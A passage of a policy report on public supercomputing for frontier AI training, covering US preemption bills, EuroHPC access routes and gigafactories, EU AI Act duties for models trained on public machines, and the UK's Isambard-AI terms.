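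The Justice Department's best-known case concerns algorithmic discrimination, not frontier models. In April, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on such discrimination in areas like lending and hiring. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the only state law the executive order named. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department's complaint relies on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be of little use against a duty to report safety incidents.

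A bipartisan proposal in Congress threatens the state laws more directly. In June, two members of the House published a draft that would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The draft would replace them with similar federal duties, but only for developers with gross revenues above $50 million.

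The sponsors introduced a revised bill in July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). An announcement on Capitol Releases describes the bill's limits on state law as narrower than the draft's. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report incidents to a new Commerce Department official.

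A federal law of this kind could have opposite effects on the university and the laboratory contractors. If it used the word "person" without defining it, the presumption that the word does not include states would help the University of California argue that it was exempt. The same law might also free the university from SB 53. UChicago Argonne, a private company with no immunity from federal law, would find it harder to avoid the new duties.

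## Who can train on EuroHPC machines, AI Factories and gigafactories?

European researchers and startups can get free computing time on machines such as JUPITER, but the largest standard grant for companies provides less than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The planned gigafactories will be large enough for training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but private consortia will finance and run them.

### Who pays and who gets the time

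EuroHPC's money comes mainly from the EU and the participating states. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU contributes up to €4.12 billion, and the states must at least match its contribution. Raffi and colleagues note that EuroHPC owns LUMI and a national center, Finland's CSC, hosts it. Leonardo and JUPITER have the same arrangement with their own national centers.

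Funders share a machine's computing time roughly in proportion to what they paid. The EU normally covers about half the cost of the largest machines, and EuroHPC awards about half their computing time through Europe-wide calls. The host country and its partners allocate the rest under their own rules. A German university can therefore apply for time on JUPITER through a national competition or through EuroHPC.

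Since January 2026, a member state has also been able to give EuroHPC part of its own share, which EuroHPC must use mainly for startups and other small companies.

### AI Factories

An AI Factory is a EuroHPC supercomputing center with added AI hardware and staff who help companies and researchers use it. *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) counts 19 of these centers, from Finland to Spain. Some build on existing machines, but in January 2026 at least ten, including those in Stuttgart, Linköping and Vilnius, were still waiting for new ones. JUPITER is the most powerful AI Factory so far.

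Companies can get access through three routes, and a fourth serves scientists and EU-funded projects. The limits in the table come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national center. The last column shows an estimate of what the largest grant could do on JUPITER at 35% utilization.

| Route | Intended users | Largest grant | Decision time | Compute on JUPITER (FLOP) |
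|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and beginners | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days | 6 × 10^21 |
| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | 6 × 10^22 |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers and EU-funded projects | 90,000 node-hours | 1 month | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| Large Scale | Industrial AI projects | 2.4 million GPU-hours | 2 weeks after a cut-off date | 3 × 10^24 |

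A company would need more than three of the largest grants to reach 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER. On Leonardo, whose chips are older, a grant of this kind provides only about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers with very large projects can also apply for Extreme Scale access, but the review takes six months.

Applicants have to be in the EU, in another participating state or in a country associated with the EU's research programs. Startups and other small companies pay nothing for innovation projects. Larger companies may eventually have a machine of their own: in July 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) sought a vendor for INNOVATE, its first industrial supercomputer, which will be in Bologna. ("JU" stands for Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC's legal form.)

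### Prizes for large models

The EU has also awarded computing time through competitions. The Large AI Grand Challenge, launched in November 2023, divided €1 million and 8 million computing hours on LUMI and Leonardo among four startups. Each winner had a year to develop a model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. An equal share of the computing time, 2 million hours, would provide about 8 × 10^23 FLOP on Leonardo, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on roughly 4 trillion tokens.

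The much more ambitious Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched in February 2026, asked for an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, a private company had to lead each team, and applicants needed to have developed models with over 100 billion parameters. The single winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for one year. The European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, which has not yet built its model.

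JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo have a combined 16-bit peak of 32.2 exaflop/s. At 35% utilization, 2.5% of that for a year is

0.025 × 32.2 × 10^18 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP

EuroHPC's other machines, such as MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, could raise the grant to about 10^25. But if the 2.5% applies only to EuroHPC's half of the machine time, the total is closer to 4.4 × 10^24. EUROPA would also need most of its time on one machine to do a single large run.

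As with Genesis-Science-1, we can't tell from the parameter count alone how much compute EUROPA will use, especially since EuroHPC JU (2026) encouraged mixture-of-experts designs. Here is how much compute a 400-billion-parameter model would need with different numbers of active parameters.

| Active parameters | Compute for 15 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, as in Arcee's Trinity Large | 1.2 × 10^24 | 128 trillion |
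| 40 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 42 trillion |
| 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | 17 trillion |
| 400 billion (all of them) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4 trillion |

An efficient mixture-of-experts model would probably stay below 10^25 FLOP. A model that used every parameter for each token would easily exceed that, but training it would take several times the compute in the grant. EUROPA may have computers besides EuroHPC's, so the grant is not a firm limit.

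OpenEuroLLM has a broader team and focuses less on model size. Led by Charles University in Prague, about 20 universities, companies and computing centers have been developing open models for Europe's languages since February 2025. The project has a budget of €37.4 million and relies on EuroHPC centers for computing time. Its early releases were reference models with about 2 billion parameters each. Training a final model with 10^25 FLOP would take about 8 million GPU-hours on JUPITER at 35% utilization.

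Developers have also used EuroHPC computing time to build much smaller models. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* describes the first model in the Dragon family, which has 3.6 billion parameters. Larger versions are due to follow.

### What the gigafactories will be

A gigafactory is an AI computing center with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI Factory. Regulation 2026/150 gave EuroHPC the legal power to support such centers in January 2026. In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion.

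EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides the seven gigafactories into two groups, or "lots". It gives their size in H100-equivalents, but EuroHPC JU expects bidders to install newer chips. The training times below assume 35% utilization and one training run on all the chips.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
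| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, Phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size, Phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money for each, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for each, Phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Time for 10^26 FLOP, Phase 1 | 134 days | 84 days |
| Time for 10^26 FLOP, Phase 2 | 45 days | 33 days |

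Even the smallest gigafactory would be slightly larger than JUPITER when it opened. At full size, any of the seven could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under seven weeks. The seven minimums add up to 600,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI's trend implies for the largest single company site in November 2026. A large gigafactory would match xAI's Colossus in September 2024.

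EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU can contribute at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must contribute at least as much as the EU. The consortium that builds the gigafactory pays for the rest, including operations. The plan for all seven gigafactories assumes about €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from companies.

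Most of the public money is not yet certain. The EU has set aside €1 billion for Phase 1, and the states' minimum contributions bring that to €2 billion. The other €8 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Without that money, the program could end up with seven sites closer in size to JUPITER than to the full gigafactories planned.

### A delayed selection

EuroHPC opened the call on July 30, 2026. The launch announcement (EuroHPC JU, 2026) set a deadline of November 12, which was later extended to December 3. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline was extended because no one had bid. That may be true, but the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline, when bidders on a project worth billions would still be preparing their offers.

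On November 5, EuroHPC again moved the deadline for the medium gigafactories, to February 4, 2027. It said member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. The deadline for the large ones stayed at December 3, so the winners are not yet known.

Ten of the states, including France, Germany and Spain, had raised concerns much earlier, in a statement recorded when the regulation passed (Council of the European Union, 2026). They supported the gigafactories but wanted the necessary conditions in place before the call.

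A gigafactory's total chip count can be misleading because the chips may be spread across several sites, and the size of the main site matters most for a frontier training run. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The call allows this if one site has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2.

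A consortium has up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating, so one that signs in mid-2027 could start as late as the end of 2028.

### How much training the public share could support

EuroHPC and the states will act as customers, promising to buy computing time for five years. The regulation also allowed EuroHPC to own part of each gigafactory's computer, but the call does not use that option. Public bodies, small companies with innovation projects and companies doing EU-funded research can use the EU's part of the computing time for free.

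Bidders set their own prices, so the amount of computing time that public money will buy is unknown. At an assumed €2 per H100-hour, the €400 million of public money for a large gigafactory's first phase would buy 200 million hours, or about 11% of its minimum capacity over five years. That is roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year at 35% utilization.

Initially, about 40% of the purchased time at large gigafactories and half at medium ones would go to ready-made AI services, such as access to finished models, rather than to training. These services suit a town hall or a small company better than a team that wants to pretrain its own model.

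A public run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 80 million GPU-hours, or 40% of the five-year purchase in this example, and would need a large block of chips at once. The operator must make a "best-efforts" attempt to provide such a block for training large models, but both parties must agree on the timing, and the operator's commercial customers will be using the same machine.

The regulation also lets EuroHPC give free computing time to projects that develop open frontier models, after a Europe-wide competition. This could support a successor to the Frontier AI Grand Challenge with far more computing power.

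### What users have to disclose and accept

EuroHPC grants computing time in GPU-hours or node-hours, not FLOP. A center can calculate from these hours the most compute a user could use there, but the user's actual total depends on utilization and on any training done elsewhere. A developer could therefore pass a legal compute threshold without any one center being able to tell from its own records.

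Gigafactories must also screen their users, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of the site. A public governance body of the Commission and the states that provide funding must approve access for non-EU organizations that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. The screening is based on who users are and where they come from, not on the size of their training runs.

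The call requires each gigafactory project to comply with the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. The consortium therefore has a contractual duty to comply, in addition to any duties the Act places on a model's developer.

Open frontier models trained with free EU computing time under the new competition must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. The January amendment adds no similar duty for other users, and a commercial customer at a gigafactory can presumably keep its model private.

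The amended rules don't restrict EuroHPC supercomputers to civilian purposes, which leaves room for defense work, but most use must still be for publicly funded research, public services or innovation by smaller companies. EuroHPC's mission now includes systems that serve "security-use needs", and its governing board can set special access rules for security projects at gigafactories.

The gigafactory call goes further and names defense-related research as a possible use, with stronger security measures. A gigafactory doesn't have to be able to handle classified data, so the most secret military work would probably go elsewhere. A project's funding program can also limit it to civilian research.

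### Public money in a privately run center

A mostly private consortium will run each gigafactory, and public bodies will buy some of the computing time, the reverse of the arrangement for Lux at Oak Ridge. Public compute usually means computers that a public body owns, leases or hosts for public purposes, and only the purchased time comes close to that description.

Each consortium must be led by an organization under European control, but its customers can come from anywhere. Under the call, the largest US cloud companies can be "anchor customers", which commit to large amounts of capacity and help make the project profitable. They can run their part of the site independently, and their services may be exempt from many of the sovereignty rules, which protect the site and its data from foreign control.

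Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the EU could end up strengthening the companies it wants to depend on less. The think tank also questions whether European demand will grow enough and whether it will require such large sites. EuroHPC answers that large customers make a gigafactory viable early on, and that bidders must have a plan to bring in more European users over time. Relying on large customers is a reasonable way to finance a site, but such a plan is much weaker than reserving a fixed share of capacity for European developers.

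One gigafactory could therefore host a university training on free EU time, a startup paying the market price and a US company renting capacity for years. An AI Factory can also expand into a gigafactory, and the EU's earlier funding counts toward the 17% limit. A center that now serves mainly public research could thus become part of a largely commercial site.

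## What does the EU AI Act require of a model trained on a EuroHPC machine?

The EU AI Act treats a model trained on a EuroHPC machine like one trained on a company's own cluster. Its requirements depend on who developed the model, how much compute they used and what they do with it afterwards. A university that keeps a very large model for its own research probably has no duties under the Act. If it plans to publish the same model, it may have to notify the European Commission before training starts.

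The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished product such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained network inside it. Most duties related to training fall on the model's provider.

### Who counts as a provider

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The definition includes any "public authority, agency or other body", so a state university, a national laboratory or a ministry can be a provider. The New York and Illinois laws cover only nongovernmental developers.

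Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include uploading the weights to a public repository and offering the model through a website. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

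When a consortium develops a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. For OpenEuroLLM, that would be Charles University. The Act also covers non-EU developers, such as the Swiss team behind Apertus, once they offer a model in the EU.

For these rules to apply, the model must also be general-purpose. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Lucie 7B took almost exactly that much compute to train. A weather model would normally fall outside the rules however much compute it took, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

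### Research, defense and open-source exemptions

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two research exemptions. One, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" is the main limit, so a university that also used its model to answer applicants' questions would probably lose the exemption. The Act doesn't define scientific research, and it defines "putting into service" only for systems, so it is unclear exactly what a developer must do with a model to qualify.

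Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the AI system or model reaches the market. The work doesn't have to be scientific, so a startup developing a commercial model on Leonardo can also rely on the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. Unlike the research exemptions, which also mention models, it mentions only systems, so one could argue that the Act still covers a military model. That argument is weak because the same article preserves the member states' powers over national security, and a ministry that keeps a model to itself normally hasn't placed it on the market.

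The line between national security and ordinary public security is a bigger problem. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, argues that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a model an intelligence service uses against foreign spies would be exempt, but one the police use against organized crime probably would not be.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data.

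To qualify for these reductions, a provider must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. A license doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires commercial users to pay. The provider can still sell optional support and restrict clearly dangerous uses. None of the reductions applies to a model with systemic risk.

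### The 10^25 presumption

Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that its model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before pretraining begins, since they must plan and reserve the computers in advance. On a EuroHPC machine, the two weeks could therefore start when the team wins its computing time. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method.

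It is unclear how this early deadline fits with Article 2(8), which exempts development work before release. The Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of pretraining and expects providers to manage systemic risks throughout it. But the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describe the duties for models as applying once a model is on the market. The guidelines partly reconcile these positions by calling for early notice from developers who train "with a view to placing the model on the market". A team with no such plan would have a good reason not to notify.

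Compute that a provider later adds to a model counts toward its total, even after release, so another update could take Apertus 1.5, at an estimated 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, over the threshold. The total excludes some operations, including those used only to test the model, to train a "teacher" model whose outputs the model learns from, or to repeat calculations to save memory.

Someone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Apertus 1.5, a third is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The new version's total would include the original training compute, which brings it to just over 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore take on the duties for a systemic-risk model by continuing to train Apertus with just one of EuroHPC's largest standard grants on JUPITER.

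| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
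| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | No | No | Yes |

A provider can argue in its notification that its model doesn't have the abilities of the most advanced models. This argument could be promising for a public developer, because the largest training runs now probably use about 400 times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission accepts that the standard for "most advanced" will rise over time. The Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, along with its benchmark results.

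The provider has to supply evidence that the model poses no systemic risk, and the duties continue unless the Commission accepts it. A promise of strong safeguards doesn't count as such evidence, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which dates from 2023. He wrote that tens of models would exceed it in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to a change and appears not to have made one since. A higher threshold would matter a great deal for public machines, since they can now support training runs of about 10^25 FLOP.

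### Rules in force in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Apertus came out in September 2025, so it doesn't get the extra time.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request information, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models even before release, although Article 2(8) would give a developer grounds to object.

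The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a university with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million. It is unclear whether a university's public funding counts as turnover. Member states can decide to what extent public bodies can be fined for breaking the rules on AI systems, but the Act gives them no such choice for general-purpose models.

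The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but didn't change the definition of a provider, the research and defense exemptions or the 10^25 threshold. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's enforcement powers kept their original dates.

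The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. His firm represents model providers, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. It would therefore oversee any model from EUROPA, the consortium it chose for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge.

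### Four models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a team trains a general language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER. This would take the whole machine about 28 days at 35% utilization and use up almost seven of EuroHPC's largest standard grants. The team's duties under the AI Act depend on what happens to the model.

A university that keeps the model for its own research has the strongest case for exemption. It developed the model only for science, so Article 2(6) excludes the model from the whole Act, and it hasn't placed anything on the market. The main counterargument is that, under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but a recital can't override an article. The university's case would be weaker if it used the model to select students, because this would affect people's rights. The exemption is also less clear if the university gives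 the weights to a partner university for a joint study, though this doesn't look like a commercial activity.

If the university publishes the weights for anyone to use, it is probably a provider. The Commission's guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and the Act's special rules for open-source models would have little purpose if free publication never counted. The university could argue that publishing research isn't a commercial activity, with some support from the guidelines, which describe small models trained by non-commercial groups purely for research as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But the Commission makes that comment to explain why it set its rule of thumb at 10^23 FLOP, and the comment doesn't exempt a model trained with 200 times as much compute.

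A research-only license would strengthen the university's argument under Article 2(6). It would also disqualify the model from the open-source exemption, but that exemption doesn't apply above 10^25 FLOP anyway. Without such a license, the university should assume it has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties in the last column of the table. If it planned from the start to publish the model, the notice would be due before training starts.

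When a company builds a product on the published weights, the university normally remains the model's provider and must give the company technical information even if they have no contract. The company is responsible for its product and must, for example, make sure users are told that they are talking to an AI when this isn't obvious. National authorities usually supervise such products, but since the July amendment the AI Office has supervised most of those made by the model's developer or by another company in the developer's corporate group.

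The company would become the provider of a new systemic-risk model if it modified the original using more than about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly the compute used to train the first Apertus 70B, so ordinary fine-tuning would stay far below it. If the university's release was purely non-commercial, the model might first reach the market in the company's product, although the company didn't develop it. The guidelines don't address this case, but they do make the company the provider if the original developer clearly ruled out use in the EU.

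A defense ministry that commissions the model could be its provider, since the definition covers anyone who has a model developed. But the Act doesn't apply while only the armed forces use the model. Under Recital 24, a military system falls within the Act once someone uses it for other purposes, even temporarily, and the civilian user is then responsible for its compliance.

The recital covers systems, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for the model. If the ministry offers the model to companies under its own name, it is the most plausible provider. If it only lends the model to another department, there may be no commercial supply and perhaps no second legal entity. But the Commission's reading would cover a welfare office that used the model to decide on benefits, because those decisions affect people's rights. The Act sets no special notification deadline for a model that crossed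 10^25 FLOP while it was exempt. Two weeks from the decision to allow civilian use seems the safest assumption. If the ministry planned civilian use from the start, the model was never exclusively military, and the notification could have been due before training.

### The computing center

The Act places no duties on a computing center merely for supplying the machine. The center doesn't have to count its users' FLOP, tell the Commission about a large run or ask whether a model will go on the market. The Act also has no equivalent of the cluster reports required by the revoked US order. The Commission's power to request information about a model applies to the provider, not the center.

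A center can still become a provider if it develops a model and releases it under its own name, or if it coordinates a consortium that does. A center that runs another developer's published model for its users wouldn't become the model's provider, though it could have duties as the supplier of an AI system.

The provider depends on the computing center to meet some of its duties under the Act. Its technical documentation has to cover the compute and energy used in training, and the center may have the only reliable energy readings. A university that trains a systemic-risk model on JUPITER must also protect the physical infrastructure, which is a building and network that Forschungszentrum Jülich runs. If an attacker stole the weights from the center's storage, the university would have to report the theft to the AI Office, but the Act doesn't require the center to tell the university. The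 university would need the center to agree to report thefts to it, in the user agreement, before training begins.

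## What do Britain and Japan do with Isambard-AI and ABCI?

Isambard-AI in Britain and ABCI in Japan could each complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months. Britain has no law on frontier AI, and Japan's AI law sets no compute threshold. A developer in either country could therefore finish such a run without telling a regulator, unless it planned to release the model in the EU. The main conditions on the developer come from whoever provides the machine or pays for it.

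### Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI with government money. The university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* dates the investment to late 2023 and the first regular users of the full machine to August 2025. Supercomputers of this size usually take three to five years to build. Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips sit in what look like four large shipping containers instead of a conventional building. The machine draws about 5 megawatts, and cooling adds only about 6% to that.

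The Isambard-AI facility cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* puts the running costs, which the government also pays, at roughly £75 million over five years.

Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national program that gives computing time to researchers and smaller companies. The program's other machine is now Zenith at Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the program's capacity twentyfold by 2030, to 420 "AI exaflops". If that figure counts sparse 8-bit arithmetic, as Isambard-AI's advertised 21 exaflops does, it equals about 105 exaflop/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. A single machine of that speed could complete 10^26 FLOP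 in about a month at 35% utilization, but the program already splits its chips between two cities.

Around 1,000 projects used Isambard-AI in its first year. If they had shared all of its time equally, each would have had about 48,000 GPU-hours, enough for 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a little less than the compute used to train AuroraGPT-7B.

### How projects get time

The limits for the two smallest routes below come from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The last column is an estimate for Isambard-AI at 35% utilization.

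| Route | Intended users | Largest award (GPU-hours) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing their code | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Sovereign AI | Startups backed by a government fund | 1 million | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| AI open access call (2026) | Researchers and AI developers | 1.4 million | 1.7 × 10^24 |

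The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, almost exactly what one training run of 10^25 FLOP would need. The largest single award could train a 20-billion-parameter model on about 14.5 trillion tokens.

Applicants to this call reviewed up to five of each other's proposals, which were then sorted into three tiers based on the reviews. The top tier had priority, and a partly random draw could decide which projects in the middle tier got time. One of the four criteria was how well a team had considered the ethics of its project. Reviewers could therefore mark down a dangerous proposal, but they judged it before any model existed.

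Companies also have to spend their own money. Computing time can make up at most 70% of a project's eligible costs for a small company doing industrial research, and at most 35% for a medium-sized company doing "experimental development", meaning work closer to a finished product.

An award doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted run. The government can pause a project to make room for urgent national needs, and usage quotas spread each project's hours over its lifetime. A team pretraining a large model would need flexibility on both the pauses and the quotas.

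Startups can get longer access to Isambard-AI through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund. The limit is a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Sovereign AI reserves this route for a small number of companies it considers strategically significant.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, is another intended user of Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the terms of the government grant, lists AI safety research among the machine's purposes and includes the institute, under an earlier name, among the public bodies it should serve. There are no public figures for how much time the institute uses. Its needs could be modest, because testing a finished model takes far less computing than pretraining one. Research on training methods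 would take more.

The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) also invited university and public-sector researchers to propose work on defense and national security, though users may not process anything above the government's lowest classification level.

The University of Bristol's best-known language models developed on Isambard-AI support Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The university hasn't published their sizes, and no training run on the machine close to 10^25 FLOP is publicly known.

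### The promised frontier AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", wording that may not have covered a university. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024 committed the government to finding suitable legislation, but Coulter noted in *Britain’s new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* that the speech proposed no specific law. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports that the 2026 speech didn't mention an AI bill.

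In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on common principles for AI before Britain passes its own law. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its November 2027 summit. The government has no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

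Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further on December 6, rejecting both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He mainly argued that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated their developers. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

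The argument is reasonable for models that American companies train abroad, but much weaker for a model trained in Bristol, because Britain already controls access to Isambard-AI and a duty to report runs on it would place no obligation on a foreign company.

AISI's early access is voluntary. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government to keep that access, and that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Narayan also promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to legislate "wherever necessary".

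The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It lists ten gaps. No law gives the government a right to examine a model, requires developers to report incidents, or lets anyone halt a deployment. Controls on training are also insufficient. The committee recommends new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. Its chair, Liam Byrne, disagrees with Reynolds and believes Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

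The closest thing to a frontier AI law is an amendment the government proposed on October 19 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Even on that reading, the clause would not require companies to report large training runs. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill doesn't fully address the wider problems of AI.

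### What Isambard-AI users agree to

Without a law on frontier AI, the contract for using the machine matters more. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* bind the institution that employs the researchers, not the researchers personally. Bristol can therefore hold a specific organization responsible even when the research team has no legal identity of its own.

Isambard-AI's main terms don't require users to test a model for dangerous abilities, before or after training. But users must run any AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". If the government published guidance on testing large models, this clause could make it binding on users without a new law. The clause wouldn't affect a company training on its own chips.

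Users must also comply with the EU AI Act "where relevant". Bristol will try to give them the information about the machine that they need to comply, which partly solves the documentation problem a university would face on JUPITER.

Users mostly disclose information on request. If Bristol has to give the government or the funding agency information about a project, the user must cooperate, including on software, data and results. Bristol can also ask for information to check compliance with the terms. Nobody has to report a run's total FLOP or announce that it will pass a threshold. However, Bristol can see the GPU-hours, and a project large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP would be hard to miss because it would use about a sixth of the machine's annual capacity.

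Under the terms on release, users own what they create but must share useful results with the public, and results must be freely available "for wider societal benefit". Model weights would probably count as results. A team that wanted to withhold a dangerous model could cite its duties under export-control and national-security law, but the main terms have no general exception for dangerous results.

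They also forbid "any commercial use", which seems to conflict with Rapid Access and Sovereign AI, both of which help companies develop products. The ban may cover selling services from the machine but not research before a product's launch. Alternatively, the startups may have separate agreements, since Bristol can agree in writing to projects outside the normal grants.

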